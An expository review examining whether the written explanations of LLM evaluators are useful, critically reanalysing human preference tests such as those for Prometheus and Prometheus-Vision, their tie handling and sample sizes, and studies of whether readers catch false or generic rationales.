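# Are the explanations written by LLM evaluators useful? Human preference tests, generic rationales and the naming of real errors

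## What an LLM evaluator's explanation is and what it is for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM evaluator, which many papers call a judge, is an LLM instructed to grade text, usually text from another model. It returns a verdict (a score or a choice between outputs) and, in most set-ups, an explanation, which is a few sentences in support of that verdict. Papers also call the explanation a rationale, feedback or a critique. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) defines a rationale as free text that justifies a preference, whether a human annotator or a model wrote it.

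Researchers turned to LLM evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, credited the method with two advantages, scalability and explainability. Scalability is easy to accept, but the value of explainability depends on how useful the explanations are. An evaluator can write a fluent paragraph to accompany a score without identifying what is wrong with the output.

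### Inputs and verdicts

Prometheus, an open evaluator model trained for grading (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *PROMETHEUS*), takes about the fullest set of inputs in common use: the instruction given to the graded model, the output to be graded, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric describes the criterion and what each score from 1 to 5 means. The reference answer is a sample that would earn a 5, so the evaluator doesn't have to solve the task itself. Many set-ups use fewer inputs. The default prompts of Zheng and colleagues contain no reference answer and replace the rubric with a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

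The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes evaluation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the evaluator, the Cs are the candidate outputs and R is the result. With n = 1, the evaluator scores a single output. With n = 2, it picks the better of two, or declares a tie if the prompt allows one. Kim and colleagues point out that scoring is harder in one respect, because the evaluator has nothing to compare the output against. Scoring is also more convenient, since nobody has to supply a second output. Comparison picks up finer differences but scales poorly, because ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. An explanation of a comparison must account for the difference between the outputs, so a fault they share does not help explain the result.

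When a rubric has several criteria, an evaluator can judge them together or one at a time. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), each LLM evaluator received one criterion at a time and returned a verdict with an explanation. Separating the criteria is meant to avoid the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality influences the ratings of the others. Evaluators have other known biases, such as favouring the first or the longer answer, and readers might hope that a written explanation would reveal them.

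### Explanation first or verdict first

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, call the two possible orders "analyze-rate" and "rate-explain". The difference matters because a language model generates each token from the tokens before it and never from those after. Let x stand for everything in the prompt, e for the explanation and v for the verdict. An evaluator that explains first produces the pair with probability

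P(e, v | x) = P(e | x) · P(v | x, e),

and one that gives its verdict first with probability

P(v, e | x) = P(v | x) · P(e | x, v).

In the second line, the factor that yields v does not contain e, so the explanation cannot have influenced the score. The score would be the same if the model stopped right after giving it. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) made this objection to the verdict-first templates then in use and proposed one in which the model gives its evidence before the score.

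The point is sound but easy to overstate. An explanation written after the verdict can still be accurate, as when a wrong date lowered the score and the evaluator then cites the date. The request for an explanation is also part of the input x, so it can shift the verdict even where the explanation itself cannot. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model told to explain its rating leans towards ratings that are easy to defend. Putting the explanation first allows it to influence the verdict but doesn't ensure that it will, since the inputs may already have made a low score nearly certain. Many current models also generate a long stretch of reasoning before the visible reply, so a verdict at the top of the reply may follow hundreds of words that the reader never sees.

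### Who uses the explanation

A developer debugging a system has thousands of scored outputs and wants to know which errors recur. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, built a tool for this. An evaluator gives every output a score and a written critique. The tool then sets aside the outputs with full marks, groups the remaining critiques into recurring issues and counts how often each one occurs. If arithmetic slips top the list, the developer can add training examples or attach a calculator. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes similar reports, which might lead a developer to reconsider the mixture of training data or the choice of metric. Scattered mistakes in single critiques do limited harm here, but vagueness does more, because a thousand critiques that complain of "a lack of clarity" make one large group that nobody can act on. Some developers are debugging the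 evaluator itself and want to find out why it gave a score that a person would not have given. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, put this first among their goals for explainable metrics.

A human rater checking a verdict needs an explanation that points to a specific place in the text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries for people looking for flaws in those summaries. Such critiques help because checking one claim takes less time than rereading everything. But a rater in a hurry may skip the check and accept the verdict because the explanation is well written.

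When a model revises its answer, it receives the critique as extra text in its prompt and writes a second version. *More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes this use from training because the model's parameters don't change. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written feedback can locate an error, name a constraint that the output broke or propose a fix. A model that follows such advice too readily will also change things that were right.

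Of all the uses of an evaluator's explanation, training is the furthest from a human reader. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, gets a reward, often a single bit, and shifts its parameters towards outputs with higher rewards. A low reward doesn't identify which sentence caused it. Song and colleagues add a critique. The model answers a prompt x₀ with y₀, a feedback provider writes a critique c₀, and the model answers again with y₁, using y₀ and c₀ as context. Training then raises the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone if y₁ gets a higher reward than first attempts do on average, and lowers it if the reward is lower. The aim is for the model to answer well the first time, without a critique. Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. People will read few of these critiques, and any errors in them can end up in the model's parameters.

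### One invented example and five properties

The following case is invented. A source article states that a firm began trading in 1978 and names its founder. A model's summary of the article gives the year as 1987. The founder's name is right, everything else in the summary is right, and the summary is rather long. An evaluator with a rubric for factual accuracy gives it 2 out of 5. Here are four explanations that might come with that score:

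- **The generic explanation:** "The summary is coherent, with minor inaccuracies."
- **The date explanation:** "The summary gives 1987 as the founding year, but the correct year is 1978." The wrong date is what lowered the score: with the date put right, the same evaluator gives a 4.
- **The name explanation:** "The summary gets the founder's name wrong." It does not.
- **The length-driven explanation:** the same sentence about 1987 and 1978, word for word, from an evaluator that marked the summary down for its length. With the date put right the score stays at 2. With the summary cut by half and the wrong date left in, it rises to 4.

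An explanation is *preferred* if readers choose it over another explanation of the same output. Pairwise preference tests measure this, as when Kim and colleagues asked people which of two pieces of feedback was the better critique. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an older, related term, plausibility, for how convincing an explanation is to people. Readers could prefer any of the four explanations. The generic explanation sounds balanced. The name explanation sounds exact, and a reader without the article open can't tell that it is false. The date explanation has merits but could still lose to a longer, more courteous one.

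A *specific* explanation makes a claim about the output being judged that a reader can check against that output. One test is whether the explanation would still fit a different summary. The generic explanation would fit a summary of a football match, but the one about 1987 would not. A specific explanation can still be false, as the one about the name is. Researchers draw the line between specific and generic explanations differently. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a separate model decide whether a rationale identifies the relevant error or the criterion of comparison, or merely restates the verdict. That standard is looser than the one above, because "less accurate than the other answer" names a criterion but would fit many outputs.

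A *correct* explanation states faults or merits that are really in the output and that matter to the verdict. Checking that they are really there requires reading the source. A missing full stop, even if real, would not be a correct explanation for a 2 in factual accuracy, because it is irrelevant to that score. The generic explanation is correct in a minimal sense, because the summary is coherent and does contain an inaccuracy, though "minor" is debatable. The name explanation is incorrect even though the low score it accompanies may be deserved, so a sound verdict can come with a false reason. A reason can also fit its verdict and still be false. A wrong name would justify a low score, but the name in the summary is right. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore measure whether a rationale agrees with its own verdict separately from whether it agrees with human preferences.

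A *faithful* explanation names what actually determined the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's real reasoning process. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls an LLM judge's explanation faithful when it reflects the features of the texts that determined the ranking. The date explanation and the length-driven explanation use the same words, so a reader can't tell which is faithful without changing the date, changing the length and running the evaluator again. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human opinions of an explanation's quality. They argue that people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any short account of a large computation leaves something out.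 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that all the available tests are proxies resting on different assumptions, so their conclusions can differ from one task or model to the next.

A faithful explanation need not be correct or specific. If the evaluator misread the founder's name and took points off for it, the explanation that cites the name is a faithful report of a mistake. If the score came from a general impression of carelessness, a vague sentence may be the most faithful explanation available. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLM research has put too much weight on convincing explanations and too little on faithful ones.

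Finally, an explanation is *useful* if it helps a person or a system do a task better than they would with the verdict alone. The verdict is the baseline because a rater or a revising model can already infer from a score of 2 that something is wrong. Leiter and colleagues class tests of usefulness as extrinsic evaluation, which measures performance on a further task, whereas faithfulness and plausibility are intrinsic properties of the explanation.

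An explanation's usefulness also depends on who uses it. The length-driven explanation helps a revising model, which corrects the year and so improves the summary, but it misleads a developer who wants to know why long summaries score badly. A revising model that trusts the name explanation will replace a correct name with an incorrect one, but a developer of the evaluator can learn from the same explanation, if it is faithful, that the evaluator misreads names. Even the generic explanation might help a rater a little by directing attention to the facts rather than the style. The date explanation is specific, correct and faithful, but it doesn't help a rater who had already spotted the date.

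As an extreme case, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that explains each prediction by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right predictions more than the wrong ones and do better at their task. The highlighting is useful to them even though, by construction, it has nothing to do with how the system reached its prediction.

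## How people choose between two explanations

Kim and colleagues ran their pairwise preference test on Prometheus's feedback in 2023, and later studies reused much of its design. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the standard evaluator, but it was expensive and closed. A small open model whose feedback people liked as much would have been a real gain.

### The Prometheus test

Kim and colleagues took 45 outputs, each with its own rubric, from three sets of test questions. Other groups had built two of the sets, MT Bench and Vicuna Bench, to test chatbots. Kim and colleagues had generated the third, Feedback Bench, with GPT-4, using the same procedure as for Prometheus's training data. The sample contained no maths or coding questions.

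Nine crowd workers took part, in three groups of three. One group compared Prometheus with GPT-4, another compared Prometheus with GPT-3.5-Turbo (a cheaper OpenAI model), and the last compared the two OpenAI models with each other. Each person went through 45 outputs, spent at least three hours on them and earned $50. The screen showed the rubric, the instruction, the output, a reference answer and the two pieces of feedback, whose order was random. The annotators answered three questions:

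1. What score would you give this output under the rubric?
2. Which feedback is the better critique of the output?
3. Why did you reject the other one?

Annotators had to answer the questions in order, so they committed to a score before comparing the explanations. For the third question, they could tick one or more of six reasons for rejecting feedback: it was inconsistent with its own score, too general and abstract, overly optimistic, irrelevant to the output, overly critical, or unrelated to the rubric. The list did not include factual error, so an annotator who found one had to record it under another reason.

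Annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.62% of cases (the paper's introduction has 58.67%) and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 79.57%. Kim and colleagues inferred from these preferences that the feedback was "meaningful and helpful", but nobody in the test used it for anything.

### Too general or too critical

When annotators chose Prometheus's feedback over GPT-4's, their main reason was that GPT-4's was too general and abstract. They rejected Prometheus's mainly because it was too critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that training Prometheus only to evaluate made it tend to look for faults.

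The third group compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and found GPT-4's feedback less abstract and more critical. GPT-4's feedback therefore seemed more general than Prometheus's but less general than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. "Too general" in this test means "more general than the other one", so it doesn't establish that GPT-4's explanations would fit many other outputs. Different people judged each pair, so some of the contrast may come from the annotators. Because they gave reasons only for rejecting feedback, the test has no record of vagueness in the feedback they preferred.

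Kim and colleagues present one example as a case in which annotators found GPT-4's feedback abstract, and it shows how loosely annotators could use that label. The question asks which way Suresh is facing if he stands facing a pole just after sunrise and the pole's shadow falls to his right. The sun is in the east, so the shadow points west, and with west on his right he is facing south. ChatGPT's reply first gave west and then settled on east. GPT-4's feedback stated that the right answer was south and that the reply had wrongly concluded east, and it gave 3 out of 5. Prometheus's feedback was longer and harsher. It wrongly stated that Suresh was facing west, criticized the reply for misapplying the movement of the sun, and gave 1 out of 5.

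By the definitions used here, GPT-4's explanation is specific and correct on the central point, while Prometheus's is specific but incorrect. The annotators still had some reason to criticize GPT-4's feedback. It opens by praising the reply for reading the information accurately, even though the reply contradicts itself, and it never locates the step where the reasoning went wrong. A reader could fairly call that soft, but "abstract" seems a poor description, since only GPT-4's feedback contains the answer.

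The example of overly critical feedback is milder. The output listed reasons to shop at small local businesses, and the rubric asked for a balanced view. Both evaluators gave it 4 out of 5, and both explanations mentioned that it neglected the case for chain stores. Prometheus's explanation added that the output hadn't gone deeply enough into how local shopping supports the economy. Since the two explanations agree on the score and the main fault, the complaint seems to be about how much criticism the feedback contained.

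The annotators' choices may also reflect the scores in the feedback. Each piece of feedback ended with the evaluator's score, and the annotators had just written down their own, so they could simply pick the feedback whose score was closer to theirs. On these 45 outputs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores had a correlation of only 0.392 with the human ones, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.897 for Prometheus. Some of the 79.57% may therefore be a preference for better scores. This problem affects the result against GPT-4 less, because the two models' scores correlated about equally well with the human ones.

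### How much 45 outputs can establish

For a win rate p from n independent judgments, the usual 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Three people each judged 45 outputs for every pair of models, giving 135 judgments. With p = 0.586, the interval is 50% to 67% for n = 135 and 44% to 73% for n = 45. The 135 judgments aren't independent, because three people who read the same two explanations will tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between two people's judgments of the same output, the 135 judgments are equivalent to about 135/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. At an illustrative ρ = 0.3, that is 84, and the interval is 48% to 69%. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the members of a group agreed.

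The preference over GPT-4 may well be real, but the data are also compatible, or very nearly compatible, with no preference. A study would need about 260 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58.6%. Preferably each judgment would be on a different output, since extra raters on the same 45 outputs add no information about how the models do on other text. The evidence for a preference over GPT-3.5-Turbo is stronger, with an interval of 68% to 91% even at n = 45.

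The published win rates also seem to leave out some comparisons. The 58.62% against GPT-4 doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 45 or 135, but it does match 51 out of 87 or 68 out of 116. Similarly, the 79.57% against GPT-3.5-Turbo matches 74 out of 93. The annotation form also offered the answers "tie" and "both are bad", and one of the printed examples is a tie, so Kim and colleagues most likely dropped these answers before computing the win rates. If so, annotators named no winner in 42 of the 135 comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they preferred Prometheus's feedback in 55% of all comparisons instead of 80%. Against GPT-4, the share would be 38% or 50%, depending on which fraction is right.

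Ties on that scale are common when people compare texts. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths using the same four options as the Prometheus form. They called 41 to 53 of the pairs equal, including 18 to 30 that they marked as equally bad. People in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers as equally good. Other studies could copy the way that study reports its results. It gives the number of ties, the agreement between people and the LLM judge on the remaining pairs (41 of 57), and a 95% interval for that share (59% to 82%).

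Annotators also disagree most about ties. Five people judged 120 pairs of answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of their disagreements one person saw a tie where another saw a winner. When both chose a winner, they mostly chose the same one. Zheng and colleagues, whose figures *MindTailor* (2026) uses as its benchmark, found a similar pattern. Two people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. Dropping ties makes a test look more reliable than it is. It also hides how often readers can't tell two evaluators' explanations apart, which a developer choosing between the evaluators would want to know.

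*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which had people compare simulated judges' questions, offers a simple remedy. It computes a strict win rate, which counts only outright wins, and a weighted one, which gives ties partial credit, and it separately lists how often annotators found a model's text bad. Such a "bad" rate would have been especially useful for Prometheus, because a win rate only ranks two explanations and one can win even when both are poor.

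### "Better or as good"

*PROMETHEUS-VISION* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the feedback comparison for an evaluator that grades text about images. Nine undergraduates proficient in English, again in three groups of three, judged feedback from Prometheus-Vision, GPT-4V (OpenAI's model with image input) and the text-only GPT-4 on 45 outputs. Three people rated each output, so each comparison has 135 judgments, reported as 135 instances. Raters judged Prometheus-Vision's feedback "better or as good" in 78 of 135 judgments against GPT-4V (57.78%) and 62 of 135 against GPT-4 (45.93%).

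These figures are weaker results than the similar-looking 58.62% for Prometheus because they count ties in favour of the model being promoted. A win rate without ties is wins divided by wins plus losses. "Better or as good" is the share of wins plus the share of ties, so with enough ties both models in a pair can score above 50%. Prometheus-Vision was rated better than or as good as GPT-4V in 57.78% of judgments, so it lost 42.22%. It won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 15.56% of the judgments. If ties were as frequent as they seem to have been in the older comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 31%, it won 27% of the time and lost 42%.

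The comparison with GPT-4 leaves less doubt about which feedback annotators preferred. If every judgment outside the 45.93% was a loss for Prometheus-Vision, annotators preferred GPT-4's feedback outright in 54% of cases, and Prometheus-Vision cannot have won overall, however many ties there were. Lee and colleagues call the two "comparable" in quality, which is defensible only because the sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight points either way.

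This result is odd because GPT-4 couldn't see the images. Lee and colleagues gave it a caption written by another model, LLaVA-1.5, along with the rubric and the reference answer. In one example in the paper, the caption mentions a Samsung cell phone, while the output under review describes a Siemens cordless home telephone. Annotators still chose GPT-4's feedback at least as often as that of the evaluator that had the image. Perhaps the reference answer supplied most of what GPT-4 needed, or perhaps annotators didn't compare the feedback with the image closely enough to notice what was missing.

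### The annotators and the test items

Kim and colleagues' crowd workers had about four minutes per output if they kept to the three-hour minimum. In that time they had to read a rubric, an instruction, an output, a reference answer and two paragraphs of feedback, give a score, choose between the paragraphs and justify the choice. The form had Korean glosses next to its English headings, so some of them may have been working in a second language. Four minutes is enough time to see which paragraph is more detailed but, as the case of Suresh suggests, little time to check whether the details are true.

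Lay annotators can be the right choice when the explanations are for ordinary users, because the developer needs to know what those users prefer, and experts may care about points that no user would notice. But it is a mistake to treat lay annotators' preferences as a sign that a critique is sound. An annotator who can't judge the output can't judge the critique either, and has to go by how it reads.

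Some comparisons also produce little agreement, whoever makes them. When participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments, two people agreed only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing the better feedback might be a clearer task, since annotators have a rubric and an output to check against, but without agreement figures for the feedback tests, nobody can say how much clearer. Low agreement would make the judgments more nearly independent and so narrow the interval, but it would also mean that annotators had no shared preference on many of the outputs.

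The choice of test items favoured Prometheus. Some came from Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, and Kim and colleagues concede that a model fine-tuned on such data should be expected to beat GPT-4 there. They make this point about scores, but it also applies to feedback. Prometheus was trained on 100,000 pieces of feedback written by GPT-4, which had been given the score in advance and told to be very detailed about the content. This trained Prometheus to write the sort of feedback that annotators preferred, on items of the same type. Kim and colleagues don't break the win rate down by question set, so the size of this advantage is unknown. A win rate for the MT Bench and Vicuna Bench items alone would have been less affected by it.

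Prometheus also benefited because the test left out maths and code, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. They give one coding example that was not part of the test, a C++ program that was supposed to count how often a given word occurs in a file. The program overwrote that word with each new word it read, so it counted every word. GPT-4 identified the bug in its feedback, but Prometheus gave the program 5 out of 5 and praised it as correct, efficient and well documented. GPT-4 would probably have done better if the test had included such items, at least among annotators who could read the code.

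### Later tests

In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) used a preference test to check a training method. They started with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned to write a rationale and then a score. This judge wrote several judgments of the same output. They paired a judgment whose score matched the reference label with one whose score didn't, trained the judge to favour the first, and repeated the cycle. Since the scores alone decided which judgment counted as better, any improvement in the rationales would be a by-product.

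Three volunteers, none of them a computer science researcher, compared rationales without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the new judge's rationales in 55% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model and in 69% of comparisons with a judge trained with best-of-N sampling, which generates many judgments and keeps the best for further training. The 62% in the paper's abstract is the average of the two, which obscures the near-even result against the starting model, the more informative comparison. Trivedi and colleagues don't state how many rationales the volunteers compared. A win rate of 55% needs about 380 independent judgments before its 95% confidence interval excludes 50%.

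This test improved on the Prometheus design in one respect. Trivedi and colleagues used only outputs that both judges had given the same score, so volunteers couldn't choose a rationale because its verdict was better. But the sample therefore leaves out every case in which the judges disagreed, and those may be the cases where a reader most needs an explanation.

The paper also includes the volunteers' comments on two items. In the first, an executive asks how to greet and address business partners in Japan, and the output recommends waving, talking casually and avoiding silences. Both rationales cover problems with the advice on formality, silence, gifts and language, but only one mentions that the greeting is wrong, which is what the executive had asked about first. All three volunteers chose the rationale that left out the greeting error, citing its depth, context and clearer account of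 the mistakes.

The task in the second item is to pick the medical inventions with an impact factor of 8 or more from a short list. The right answer is penicillin and the X-ray machine, but the output also included the stethoscope and the light bulb. The losing rationale correctly objects to the light bulb but wrongly says that the output omits penicillin. The winning rationale correctly objects to the light bulb, the missing inventors' names and the listing of four inventions instead of two, but it wrongly says that the output found no correct invention, when it had found both. Neither rationale mentions the stethoscope. The volunteers praised the winner as more specific, comprehensive and detailed, and none of their comments points out a false statement in either rationale. Their choice is reasonable because the winner names more real errors, but a tally of wins would count it the same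 as a choice between two accurate rationales. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) recommends rating separate attributes instead of making a single binary choice.

The evaluators in these human tests all date from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates are a poor guide to how readers would rank the explanations of current models. Some newer work replaces the human readers with another model. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a short assessment for each criterion and a second model to use that assessment to predict the human rating. A third model, Qwen-3-VL-32B, then accepted or rejected each explanation on its own. To be accepted, an explanation had to cite relevant evidence, connect it to the task, contain enough substance for a reader to follow the evaluation, and be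 distinguishable from a generic justification.

Unlike a pairwise test, this procedure allows all the explanations to be judged bad. Qwen accepted 98.2% of the explanations for text summaries, 84.6% for the safety of an AI assistant and 99.9% for book recommendations. When Ghari and colleagues replaced some of the criterion assessments with generic text, acceptance fell to 68.0%, 33.8% and 84.6%, respectively. They read the drop as evidence that Qwen can detect differences in usefulness, and to a degree it is. A partly generic explanation can also keep enough substance to deserve acceptance. But accepting 84.6% of the deliberately weakened explanations for book recommendations is lenient, and the test could hardly separate the two training methods compared, whose acceptance rates differed by less than one percentage point on every task.

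*It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025) repeated a human study of rationales with GPT-4o in place of the human raters and found the same trends, but stronger. Those rationales came from models answering questions, not from evaluators. If the same holds for evaluators' explanations, a model rater will usually prefer the same explanation as people do but make a narrow preference look like a clear one.

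## Whether a preferred explanation is a better one

Kim and colleagues took people's preference for Prometheus's feedback as a sign that the feedback was meaningful and helpful. Getting from "people chose this explanation" to "this explanation is better" takes four premises:

1. Readers check the explanation against the output.
2. They can recognise a real error.
3. They reward correctness above fluency.
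4. What they reward is what helps them.

The first three don't have to hold every time. Suppose one explanation is correct and its rival makes a false claim. Let q be the chance that a reader checks and spots the false claim, w the chance that such a reader picks the correct explanation, and s the chance that a reader who missed the false claim picks it anyway. The correct explanation then wins with probability

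q·w + (1 − q)·s.

If the two explanations read equally well, readers who miss the false claim choose the correct explanation half the time (s = 0.5), so it wins overall even if only a few readers catch the claim. If the false explanation reads better, the correct one can lose. In an invented example where 90% of readers who catch the false claim prefer the correct explanation (w = 0.9), but only 30% of those who miss it do (s = 0.3), the correct explanation loses unless more than a third of readers catch the claim. So the argument depends on how often readers catch errors and on how strongly style sways those who don't.

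### Checking the explanation against the output

Most annotators read the responses they rate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowd workers some responses that a model had written to a different request. The workers rated these below the response beside them more than 97% of the time, which they couldn't have done by clicking at random.

Readers can see at a glance that a summary is about the wrong news story, but they have to check the source to find out that 1987 should be 1978. The same annotators agreed closely on whether a response refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) and less well on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the effort of fact-checking. An attention check is therefore evidence that readers look at the text, but the argument holds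 only if they also verify particular claims in it.

### Recognising a real error

A pairwise test may itself help readers spot falsehoods. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. For some responses, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. When people ranked responses side by side for trustworthiness, they placed these below the responses with ordinary explanations. When they rated each response separately, the difference disappeared.

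This is good evidence for comparing explanations in pairs, but it also limits what the comparison can predict. Users of an evaluator normally see one explanation per verdict, so they may accept a false claim that they would have noticed if they had seen a second explanation.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested recognition where readers need no special knowledge. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. The 3,000 new ratings moved as follows from the ratings that other people had given without any argument:

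| Argument shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

The arguments made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With no argument, people rated right answers to the social questions about 1.8 points above wrong ones. Whichever arguments they saw, the gap fell to between 0.9 and 1.0 points. For general knowledge questions, it fell from 1.9 points to between 1.1 and 1.5. An argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it.

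One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer on the grounds that people in many households share bedrooms. An evaluator can likewise write a fluent criticism of an output that has little wrong with it.

Some of the change in ratings is reasonable, because plausibility comes in degrees and a reader who hadn't thought of shared bedrooms has some reason to go from 5 to 4. Participants also rated the answers, not the arguments, so the evidence about preference is indirect. Still, a reader persuaded by a weak criticism is unlikely to reject it in a preference test. People would also know less about a legal summary or a C++ program than about bedrooms, so they would be less able to resist an evaluator's explanation of one.

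In a smaller study, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people whether explanations of a software agent's actions in a simulated search-and-rescue task contained false statements. The researchers found no significant link between the invented facts that participants flagged and those really there, and concluded that people can't reliably detect them. That conclusion is too strong for the data. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 means no link, and its standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been very bad at the task or fairly good at it.

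### Rewarding correctness above fluency

The strongest support for this premise comes from *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, which examines what people respond to when they choose. It uses existing human choices between pairs of model answers to 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 80 from MT-Bench. GPT-4o filtered the Chatbot Arena questions to keep mathematical and logical ones.

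In the study, three LLMs scored each answer on 12 attributes: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. The three lead authors also scored a random sample by hand. The study then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from the scores.

SHAP values show how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. Suppose the predictor gives an average answer a 50% chance of being chosen and gives a particular answer 80%. SHAP divides the extra 30 points among the 12 attributes. In principle, it adds the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Attributes that often change predictions by a large amount, up or down, rank as important.

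Four sets of scores on two datasets give eight rankings of the attributes. Correctness is in the top five in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Grammar is never in the top five, which counts against the view that people simply choose the better-written text.

Plausibility is hard to separate from correctness. The study defines plausibility as whether a rationale "sounds right" or seems believable, regardless of truth. Most correct answers also sound right, so when readers prefer one, that is evidence for both attributes. SHAP can't show which attribute readers cared about, because when two attributes are correlated, how it divides credit between them depends on which one the predictor happened to rely on. Cases where a correct answer sounds wrong or an incorrect one sounds right would help distinguish the two, but the analysis doesn't examine those cases separately.

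The LLMs' correctness scores also contain errors that make correctness look more important than it was. In one printed example, the answer that people chose contains an algebra mistake and reaches a wrong result, but GPT-4o gave it full marks on every attribute, including correctness. The choice was sensible because the rejected answer only repeated the question, but the predictor was trained on the pair as if people had chosen a correct answer. In the lead authors' own scores, which are less prone to this problem, correctness ranks first on MT-Bench but fourth on Chatbot Arena, behind completeness, plausibility and arithmetic accuracy.

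These are answers to maths and logic questions, not evaluators' explanations. A reader who knows the solution to an equation can reject a wrong answer from its last line, but an explanation of why a summary earned 2 out of 5 has no final answer to compare with a known solution. The study lists its narrow range of tasks as a limitation, along with its use of only three annotators, all lead authors, and the lack of a formal measure of their agreement.

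Correctness seems to matter less when the task is less clear-cut. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowd workers gave overall scores to summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group marked ten types of error. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less.

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone with hidden instructions that told the models to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own careful annotation, and they missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality (0.68), though good answers may come across as more assertive. Readers could therefore overlook a confident evaluator's mistakes and also rate it higher for its tone.

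*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people gave higher ratings to a model's reasoning when it led other models to accurate answers and when it led them to consistent ones. The link was stronger for consistency, but models can agree on a wrong answer. The comparison covers only four combinations of models, so it at most suggests a pattern.

After the search-and-rescue study, Zhang and colleagues interviewed participants about explanations that described the wrong strategy, such as clearing rubble when the agent was exploring rooms. Some participants acknowledged that these explanations didn't fit the agent's behaviour but still liked them as much as the accurate ones, or more. They reasoned that the explanations could have been valid for an agent with a different strategy. Because these participants had already recognised the problem, closer attention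 or more knowledge would not have changed their choice.

### Whether people like what helps them

A preferred explanation is sometimes a better one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which different groups received different kinds of support along with an AI's answer. The group given LLM-written explanations rated its support highest for clarity and understanding, and also got the most questions right. If this were generally true, developers could ask people which explanations they liked instead of running an expensive experiment to find out which ones helped.

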